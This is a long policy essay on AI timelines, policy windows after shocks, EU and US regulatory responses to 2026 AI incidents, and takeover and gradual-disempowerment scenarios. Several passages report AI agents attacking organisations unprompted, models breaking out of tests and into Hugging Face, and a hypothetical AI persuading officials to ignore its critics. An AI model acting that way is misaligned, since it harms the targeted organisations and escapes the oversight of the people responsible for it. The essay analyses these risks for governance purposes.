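| **Shared AI faults** | Minor incidents; larger failures only in ordinary software | Plausible as dependence grows; no direct evidence |

Cyberattacks are the most likely source of the first large shock, since AI already makes them cheaper and attackers can use new models within months. That shock could come before 2030 even if human-level AI doesn't arrive until 2045, and it wouldn't require faster economic growth. A shock to jobs depends much more on how quickly firms reorganise, so if a labour ministry and a security agency both expect long timelines, the ministry can reasonably expect more warning.

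## Is policy easier to influence before or after the first shocks?

Laws are usually easier to pass after a shock, but their contents are easier to shape beforehand. The American response to the AI incidents of summer 2026 has followed this pattern so far. Officials who acted within weeks mostly used powers they already had or revived old proposals. Congress had several bills but no agreement on any of them, and hadn't passed a law on advanced AI by early December.

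### How a policy window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up some problems and ignore others. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that major change needs a problem that officials recognise, a proposal that is ready to use, and the political will to act, all at the same time. These develop largely independently. For example, specialists may spend years refining a proposal that no minister wants, or an election can bring in a government eager to fix a problem that nobody has a plan for.

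A policy window is the limited period in which advocates can bring together a recognized problem, a proposed solution, and political support. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree, or move on to the next crisis. Kingdon found that successful advocates have a proposal ready beforehand and attach it to whatever problem comes along.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a good law passes only if officials recognise the problem, they have the will to act, and a good proposal is ready, and that these three conditions are independent. In a quiet year, there is a 20% chance that officials recognise the problem and a 30% chance that they have the will to act. After a shock, those chances rise to 90% and 60%. Early drafting raises the chance that a good proposal is ready from 30% to 80%. This adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a good law in the quiet year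 (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) and 27 points after the shock (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). In this example, most of the benefit of drafting comes after the shock, but only if the drafting was done beforehand.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or a sign of worse to come, concentrated in one place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 was one such event. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland also found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policies for reducing future damage. Scientists and engineers had organised around an earthquake programme, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed hurricane relief.

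Some AI shocks wouldn't fit his definition. If firms gradually stop hiring beginners, people won't all learn about it at once, so a slow takeoff could disrupt a labour market without opening a policy window. A cyberattack that stopped benefit payments nationwide would probably open one the same day.

### Scarce attention, then scarce time

Before a shock, few people compete to shape policy, so a handful of specialists can settle how a bill defines a dangerous model or how quickly a company must report an accident. But legislators have little reason to spend time on the bill, and one powerful opponent can stop it. In early 2026, Utah's legislature considered a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it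 was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

After a shock, legislators want to act but have much less time to think, and many more people are trying to influence them. Interests are also more entrenched. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction, and that the chipmaker Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive testified. Neither had much reason to do this when AI was a minor issue.

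The technology scholar David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in the early 1980s. When a technology is new, governments can still change its course, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is known, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing its course is expensive.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Congress approved an emergency rescue for the banks within three weeks. The lasting reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, became law on 21 July 2010, about 22 months after the collapse. Regulators then had to write much of the detail, and they didn't finish the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, until December 2013.

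Some of the ideas in Dodd-Frank predated the crisis. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect people from dangerous financial products. Her proposal had little chance of becoming law at the time, but it was available when Congress needed one, and Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau along similar lines.

If Congress took the same 22 months to act after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it would pass an AI law in May 2028. That would be early in a fifteen-year lead-up, but too late to affect the automation of AI research if that happens during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, those 22 months would bring nearly four years of progress at the old rate. Banks in 2010 were still recognisably the same as in 2008, so legislators could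 take their time without losing track of what they were regulating.

Congress may not act even that quickly. The elections of November 2008 gave one party the presidency and both houses, while in 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who can veto its bills. But Congress spent much of 2009 on the recession and health care, and it may have more time for AI.

### The EU AI Act

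The European Union started its AI law well before any shock, so it offers a test of early action.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament approves its version, with rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
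| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI begin |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postpones the duties for high-risk uses |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk uses, such as in hiring; the original date was August 2026 |
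| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products; the original date was August 2027 |

The 2021 proposal concentrated on high-risk uses and largely missed the general-purpose models that became the main concern. Lawmakers added rules for those models under public pressure, and the Commission could enforce them 44 months after ChatGPT came out. Most of the high-risk duties will begin later, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

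EU lawmakers could move quickly because they already had a bill to amend. If the Commission had started from nothing when ChatGPT came out and needed as long as it did from April 2021 to August 2026, its enforcement powers would have begun in about March 2028. Those powers, which include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, instead began in August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The early bill had a serious gap, but having it saved Europe more than a year and a half.

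Acting early may not avoid lobbying, however, because companies with a lot at stake can get involved long before the public does. EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, and in September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper, later obtained by TIME magazine, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version of the AI Act that Parliament approved in 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

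The Act was still open to change after it passed. The Commission justified delaying the high-risk duties partly by saying that the technical standards weren't ready. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the Omnibus as deregulation in response to growing geopolitical competition. Both explanations may be right, since governments that want a delay can cite unfinished standards as a respectable reason for one.

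### The American response in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 did little lasting damage compared with a financial crisis. But AI agents had attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to, and this frightened people who had ignored earlier warnings. The table lists the main actions around that time and how far each was a response to the incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Was it a response to the incidents? |
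|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Illinois enacts SB 315, a law on the most advanced AI models | No, it came first |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part in the Hugging Face breach | |
| By 17 September | Eleven AI bills have cleared House committees, but none has reached the floor | Partly; at least some were already under way |
| By 18 September | California's governor orders new AI safety plans | Yes, using parts of an older bill |
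| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Largely, along with warnings from AI executives |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation | No, it had started earlier |
| 4 October | President Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" | Indirectly, after meeting the companies |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI | Partly; their main complaint is harm to children |
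| Mid-October | The FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly; an existing investigation takes up the incidents |
| 28 October | New York restricts how companion chatbots treat children | Mostly no |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | No, though AI influenced some votes |
| By 17 November | California's attorney general sues OpenAI over its safety claims | Probably in part |
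| November | House members form an AI safety caucus; a Democrat reworks the main bill on advanced AI | Largely, building on an existing bill |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories set deadlines | It follows from the accord |

The incidents do not explain all of the state legislation. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and it followed similar laws in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). All three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). States were therefore adopting such laws before the summer, when Congress and the White House were doing little or opposing them.

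The FTC investigation was under way before OpenAI's disclosure, Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, though it also looks like a response because the agency confirmed it during the alarm. The incidents then gave the agency more to investigate. By mid-October, it had demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is not a convert to AI safety and has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

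State attorneys general similarly added a new concern to a type of lawsuit they already knew how to bring. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to users. The eight states that sued in October made similar complaints about ChatGPT and children, but they also asked courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The courts haven't ruled on the allegations.

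The clearest real response came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety plans within about eight weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The work people did on that bill in 2024 became useful when the governor needed something quickly, although an executive order is weaker than the law they wanted.

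The White House also responded quickly, but with much weaker measures. Earlier in September, Trump had called warnings about AI a "HOAX". On 29 September, he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" so, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026). Walker reports that the accord's rules resemble what the companies were already doing.

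The companies in the accord have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet those dates, outsiders will have some evidence that the accord changed behaviour. The accord may also give officials a reason to say they have dealt with the problem, one of the ways Kingdon thought policy windows close.

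### Will Congress use its window?

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, setting safety standards and requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thought Trump might even sign it.

Democrats would find it difficult to pass an AI law without Trump's signature. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so they need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming every Democrat votes in favor. Wiblin thinks getting past a filibuster is probably achievable for an AI bill, but overriding a veto would be pretty hard at today's level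 of concern. He suggests that Congress could meanwhile pass measures popular in both parties, attach funding for AI oversight to bills that keep the government running, question nominees, and make company staff testify under oath.

The election gave Congress less specific guidance on AI than the size of the majority suggests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may not care whether a laboratory tests its models for dangerous abilities. Local voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 were in Ohio and some only changed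 planning rules. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important driver of the backlash.

A month after the election, legislators still hadn't agreed on a bill's main provisions. Ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on advanced AI, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes.

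Social media is a discouraging precedent. After the 2016 election, Congress gave the platforms a lot of attention but never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating. The journalist Casey Newton makes this comparison, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that courts could end up doing most of the regulating of AI too. But Congress now has more detailed bills on AI than it had on social media in 2016, and AI companies are asking for at least some regulation. Hashim's prediction is possible, though early 2027 looks optimistic because legislators haven't settled what they want.

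### Is a year during takeoff worth more than a year before it?

Some defenders of short timelines and slow takeoff argue that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, because officials regulate in response to what they can see. Once powerful systems are in use, governments can study real accidents, draft rules for them and correct those rules when they fail. The public can also learn what AI does well and badly, whereas before takeoff people have to guess. On this view, reaching takeoff sooner can be worthwhile if that makes takeoff last longer.

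Let *v* be the value of a year during takeoff divided by the value of a year before it. Giving up *x* years beforehand to gain *y* years during takeoff is worthwhile if:

*v* × *y* > *x*

If moving faster now removes twelve months before takeoff and adds six months during it, the trade is worthwhile only if *v* is more than 2. The total time until human-level AI or superintelligence is six months shorter, so each month gained has to be more than twice as useful as each month lost.

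The value of *v* could easily be larger than 2 for getting laws adopted. Wiblin thinks willingness to act on AI could soon be 10 or 100 times what it is now. But *v* could be less than 1 for writing the laws, because the same few experts would be advising on emergencies, answering journalists and trying to understand a new model every few months. A single value of *v* obscures this difference. Someone with no proposal ready gets much less out of a year during takeoff than someone who spent the previous five years preparing one.

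The argument also holds only if an earlier takeoff would be slower, which depends on compute overhang, as discussed above. Otherwise, the value of visible evidence is a good reason to want a slow takeoff, but not an early one.

Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, agrees that the important decisions will come late but is much more worried about the conditions in which governments will make them. He thinks the most dangerous period will fall between the wide use of human-level AI and the development of superintelligence, and will last at least several years. By then, AI may have put many office workers out of work, left some countries far behind others, and changed faster than governments can follow. Institutions will be open to drastic measures, some sensible and some disastrous.

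His period begins later than the first large shock, but many of the same pressures could appear during the lead-up if weaker AI is disruptive enough. He recommends improving the political conditions now by getting unions and parties to discuss job losses, widening access to AI so that fewer countries feel threatened, and bringing people who understand AI into government. He thinks specific policies for superintelligence are premature, because nobody knows enough about the systems or the governments that will have to deal with them.

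Wiblin, by contrast, wants people to draft excellent laws now for use in the days and weeks after the next alarming event. The two recommendations conflict less if the drafts cover problems that already exist. California's revived bill dealt with a kind of risk people could already describe in 2024, and parts of it were still usable in 2026. The EU's 2021 proposal tried to anticipate which uses of AI would matter and missed the models that became most important. Rules on incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection depend less on how future systems work, so they are probably safer to draft early than detailed technical limits.

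### Shocks can produce bad rules

Kingdon's theory explains which proposals get adopted, but these aren't necessarily the best ones. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that law-enforcement officials had wanted for years. Their proposals were ready, but critics had very little time to examine them.

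Wiblin expects similar pressure after a severe AI incident. Regulation has so far tried to improve safety while interfering with business as little as possible, but an angry public might start to see interference as good in itself. Many legislators would know little about AI and would need a message simple enough to persuade voters. He expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan. Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a permanent ban.

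Whether that would be a bad rule depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, so data-centre bans are a more neutral example of panic. They respond to something voters can see, but they are a poor way to make AI safer, because a company can move its computers to another state or country and train the same model there. Local people may still have good reasons not to want a data centre nearby.

Writing rules before a shock doesn't guarantee good rules either. One panelist in Ojanen and colleagues' survey said that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed. Early drafting gives critics time to find mistakes, but they can't find the ones that depend on technology nobody has built yet.

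### Partial alarm can intensify a race

Alarm can also make governments speed up AI development. Moderately alarmed officials may believe that advanced AI would bring enormous power without believing that they could lose control of it, and the obvious response is to build it before anyone else does. If officials are only mildly worried, concerns about jobs, children and fraud may be enough to slow AI somewhat. If they become convinced that superintelligence would threaten them whoever built it, they have a reason to seek an agreement with rival countries.

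A country that expects to be weaker in five years may prefer to act now. Leicht gives historical examples of escalation fuelled by fear of a rival's coming technological advantage, including the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and Germany's decisions in 1914.

A shock's effect on policy therefore depends largely on what people blame for it. An AI system breaking out of a test and attacking a company naturally suggests that developers can't control their systems, while a foreign espionage group using AI to attack hundreds of organisations naturally suggests that the country needs better AI of its own. Both kinds of incident happened in 2026, so that year's evidence can support either conclusion.

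Congress has found it easier to unite around chip controls than around a bill on advanced models. After reports that restricted Nvidia chips might have reached China, lawmakers circulated revised versions of several chip-control bills to include in the annual defence law. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported including restrictions, while the bill on advanced models had lost its bipartisan agreement, at least for now. Chip controls don't necessarily intensify a race. Wiblin thinks they could strengthen America's position if it ever wants a treaty with China. But they could equally convince China that it has to catch up by any means available.

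Public opinion points the other way. In a September poll that the Associated Press cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and Wiblin cites another in which four in five wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. But Trump considers the industry critical to global competition and the stock market, and his veto matters more than public opinion. This objection is the most serious of the three for anyone who plans to wait for a shock, because more attention could make the policy worse as well as more likely to pass.

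### Governments may still be too slow

A long lead-up does little to help a government that can't keep up with AI in that time. In the first round of the European survey by Ojanen and colleagues, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave regulatory gaps. Only 9% thought it likely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years.

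Of the 203 experts invited in April 2024, 22 answered the first round. Only five of them worked for the European Commission or Parliament, so the 81% is weak evidence of what officials expect. People who already worry about AI governance may also have been more willing to answer. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which collects expert opinions over several rounds and is meant to find disagreements as much as consensus, so it wasn't designed to measure opinion precisely.

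One respondent on the panel disputed that law must lag behind technology, arguing that regulation sets out the values new technologies have to meet and so doesn't need to describe each one. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, can apply to a model that nobody had imagined when legislators wrote the rule. Rules with technical thresholds adapt less well. The FRONTIER Act and Utah's failed bill both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and better algorithms could let developers build equally dangerous models below that line.

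In the second round, the experts rated enforcement as the most important factor in keeping the AI Act up to date. About 84% considered sufficient resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities important, and 67% very important. Fewer rated the wording of the law, including its definition of AI, as highly. This is a problem for a plan that relies on acting after a shock. Congress can pass an emergency law in three weeks, as it did for the banks in 2008, but an agency can't recruit and train people to test advanced models that quickly, especially when AI companies want to hire the same people.

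## Can the chance to act close before the danger is obvious?

A slow takeoff gives governments years between the first large shock and human-level AI, but those years help only while people can still change the outcome. Some chances to act will probably pass early, without any event the public would notice. It is harder to defend the larger claim that people in general could lose their influence over the future without ever getting a clear warning.

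### Kokotajlo's case against output as a clock

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued against basing plans on the growth of world output. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI needs to know when their efforts will stop making a difference, which he calls the point of no return. He expects this influence to decline gradually rather than disappear in a single day.

Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but they may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays:

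Date when output speeds up = date of the abilities that raise growth + delay

Point of no return = date of the abilities that cause it + delay

Suppose AI that could transform the economy exists in 2030, but companies need six years to build the products and factories that use it, so economic growth speeds up in 2036. Suppose also that AI that could help a faction seize a government exists in 2032, and the faction needs two years to use it. The point of no return then comes in 2034, two years before the growth figures change, even though the AI that could transform the economy came first.

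Kokotajlo gives several reasons why power might shift faster than economic output. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Conquest can also be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. Persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that countries can no longer agree on safety measures.

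He also thought that a dangerous AI might only need to persuade officials to keep ignoring its critics, who in 2020 were a small group of researchers and bloggers. That would be harder now that Congress has an AI safety caucus and most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

A takeoff can pass Christiano's four-year test even if the point of no return came earlier. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output later grows gradually enough for the takeoff to count as slow, but by then nobody can use the extra time.

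His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend.

### Does influence really disappear first?

Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already remarkable by 1700. By his figures, Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% is fast by ancient standards, because over 6,000 years it would multiply a population more than 4,000 times. So an observer with good figures for the leading countries might have noticed something unusual. Kokotajlo answered that by 1700 it was too late anyway, but he accepted that the example supported his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

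Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return, because he thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could deploy each system widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. In the example above, cutting the economic delay from six years to three would move the speedup to 2033, a year before the point of no return instead of two years after it.

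The slow changes in most workplaces so far support Kokotajlo on this point. A commenter on his post added that major technologies can even reduce output at first, because firms have to pay for reorganisation before they see the benefits. Output is therefore a poor measure of how much time is left to act. It is much less certain that the point of no return will come before growth accelerates, since the case for this rests on scenarios, and Kokotajlo himself says it could come years afterwards.

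### Why later AI can't solve everything

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some work can be left for more capable AI, but that some problems will arise before AI can solve them. There's little point in spending a decade searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. But people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. More capable AI couldn't easily restore the balance of power afterwards, because the people who had seized power would control it.

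Early decisions can also shape later ones. Governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build in the 2030s. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a careless clause in a new one could still apply when companies start mining asteroids.

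Some remedies take years no matter how good the advice is. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn the subject, and voters may have to wait four years to replace a president. These delays do more harm when technology advances faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, which would have shortened the Cuban Missile Crisis from 13 days to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

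Agreement may also be easier before anyone knows who will gain from it.

### A worked example: a deal between the United States and China

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise, before either builds superintelligence, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of getting all of them.

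To see when such a deal would stop being possible, suppose that the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%. Suppose also that a share *x* is worth √*x* to either country, so that each extra slice is worth less than the one before. For a country that gives itself a probability *p* of winning:

Value without the deal = *p*

Value with the deal = *p* × √0.8 + (1 − *p*) × √0.2 ≈ 0.447 + 0.447*p*

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader without deal | Leader with deal | Rival without deal | Rival with deal |
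|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The leader prefers the deal until its chance of winning reaches about 81%. If that chance is 60% at the start of 2027 and rises by six percentage points a year, the leader will stop preferring the deal in mid-2030. Negotiators who need three years would have to start by mid-2027. Superintelligence might still be years away in 2030, and the public might see nothing unusual, because the best evidence of who is ahead comes from models that companies haven't released.

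Overconfidence could close the window for an agreement sooner. If two countries each think they have an 85% chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but neither will sign.

The result depends heavily on how leaders value power. If a share of power is worth exactly its size, the deal is worth 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and a country prefers it only if *p*, its chance of winning, is below 50%. The country that is ahead would then always refuse. A president who mainly wants to be stronger than the other side might well think this way.

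Enforcement is an even bigger problem. A country that has built superintelligence has little reason to keep its promise, so its rival needs some way to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe automated systems that could hold countries to their treaties, but these may arrive too late for this deal. The example shows how a chance to act could pass without an obvious warning, but it doesn't establish that the chance to make this deal exists now.

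### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and customers can shop elsewhere. If AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

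A general strike stops most of the economy if people do 60% of a country's work, but if they do only 5%, the government can probably wait until the strikers run out of money. Each job that firms automate makes strikes weaker, and every firm may be making an ordinary business decision that its competitors have more or less forced on it.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another. People with less income have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to defend the income they have left. AI could also produce most of the news, entertainment and arguments that people see, including arguments for giving AI more control.

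Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on oil income have less reason to look after their citizens, and that taxes on AI could have the same effect. It therefore recommends passing AI tax laws before governments lose the incentive to share the money. The paper overstates its case when it claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still answers to its voters, which supports the advice to build the institutions first.

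Dependence on AI can also become hard to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI-run operations so fast that only more AI can keep up. People gradually lose the skills to take over again, and switching off the AI becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

But people can depend on a system without being disempowered, just as a city can depend completely on its water company and still replace the managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

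### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the most convincing scenarios for gradual disempowerment need either misaligned AI or a small group of people with too much power. If AI systems serve their owners, people can ask them for advice, have them invest money, tax the proceeds, and respond to the problem as they see it develop. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post about the paper, also thinks concentrated human power is more likely than complete human disempowerment.

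Defenders of the paper reply that property and taxes depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. They also ask whom a government's AI would serve. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. An AI that faithfully served a ministry might likewise leave the minister with almost no say over the ministry's decisions.

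The comparison with kings has a weakness, because monarchs didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI fought for it until their opponents beheaded them. People who noticed they were losing control to AI might fight for it too.

Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection to gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political organisation and open conflict. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. In 2026, American voters restricted data centres in dozens of places while unemployment was still low, which supports him to some extent. But opposition to a data centre doesn't preserve a parliament's control over an automated army, and governments have less need to listen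 to protesters whose labour they no longer need.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit criticises another common response, that future aligned AI will take care of the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about timing applies here too. AI can advise people to reform an institution, but those people need enough power to carry out the reform.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asks whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad at all. The aristocracy lost much of its influence through industrialisation, and few people regret that. But aristocrats kept their legal rights and could take part in the new economy, and nobody can promise people the same in an economy that can run without them. In any case, Barnett is questioning whether the chance to act is worth preserving, not when it closes.

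Davidson and Jedlička give good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose influence without noticing. Their arguments are less reassuring about a small group using AI to gain power, because such a group would have the means and the motive to hide what it was doing.

### Why the case for strong action can weaken

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for regulating a complex system can get weaker as evidence of harm accumulates, though people usually expect it to get stronger. In a complex system, many connected parts affect one another and a small failure can spread. For example, closing a border can stop an epidemic while there are few cases. Months later, officials know far more about the disease, but closing the border achieves much less because the disease is already everywhere.

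They add that the cost of waiting often keeps multiplying, while the cost of acting early usually grows by a steady amount. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million a month, and the damage it prevents starts at $1 million and doubles every month. After five months, the precaution has cost $50 million and the damage without it would be $32 million. After ten months, the precaution has cost $100 million and the damage would be $1,024 million.

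If only one warning in twenty is real, however, the expected damage after ten months falls to about $51 million, and the precaution costs more than it saves. After twelve months, the expected damage is about $205 million and the precaution has cost $120 million, so it is worthwhile again. The argument therefore depends on how long the damage would keep doubling and how often the warnings are right. Kolt and colleagues apply it to risks that are likely to spread quickly and exponentially. In those cases, they want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, for example by requiring more safeguards when early safety tests find a dangerous ability.

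The argument fits a software flaw that spreads through connected systems much better than the slow replacement of office workers. It also fits open-weight models, because no government can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it. If these models' lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks also applies to a new dangerous ability, governments may have only that long after the first company develops it to keep it from becoming widely available. After that, they can still fix vulnerable systems and prosecute attackers.

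### Signs that a window is closing

| Sign | Window that may be closing | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| World output speeds up | Almost any | Poor, because it may come years too late |
| AI companies' share prices soar | Action before powerful AI is in use | Earlier than output, but investors also respond to fashion |
| One country or company pulls far ahead | Deals to share power or benefits | Good with access to unreleased models, otherwise weak |
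| Negotiators set a date for a treaty | The chance to set a precedent | Very good, though talks often run late |
| A developer prepares to publish a dangerous model's weights | Control over who can use it | Very good, if the developer gives notice |
| Wages supply a falling share of tax revenue | Workers' political influence | Easy to measure, but governments may still answer to voters |
| Staff can no longer do the work without AI | The chance to reverse dependence | Good if the organisation tests it |

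Kokotajlo agrees that AI companies' share prices are a significantly better indicator than world output. But share prices measure expected profit, and a company could become very profitable without weakening anyone's control over AI, or could gain a dangerous amount of influence before it made much money.

How people use chatbots might give an earlier sign, but it is hard to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, distinguishes deference from disempowerment. Following an AI's advice isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes one if, for example, it distorts the user's picture of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really the user's own. If more people take AI's advice, that could therefore simply mean the advice has improved.

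Official decisions raise the same difficulty. If human reviewers overturn only 1% of an AI's decisions on benefit claims, the AI may be right 99% of the time, or the reviewers may be approving nearly everything without checking. An agency can test which is true by planting 100 known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 90, they still have real control over the decisions, but if they catch 10, they have already lost most of it. The agency can also switch the AI off for a day. This would be inconvenient, but it would show whether staff can still pay people without the AI, long before a crisis did.

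## Is it better to prepare now or to wait for more evidence?

Governments should start now on preparations that take years and would help in many different futures, such as training staff who can test AI models. Detailed rules for particular kinds of AI can usually wait, because early ones are likely to be wrong and officials can write rules faster than they can hire and train people. Governments probably can't count on a clear warning several years before the first large shock. If they could, waiting would make more sense.

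### Easy to steer or easy to understand

David Collingridge described the choice between acting early and waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control before people know enough to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change.
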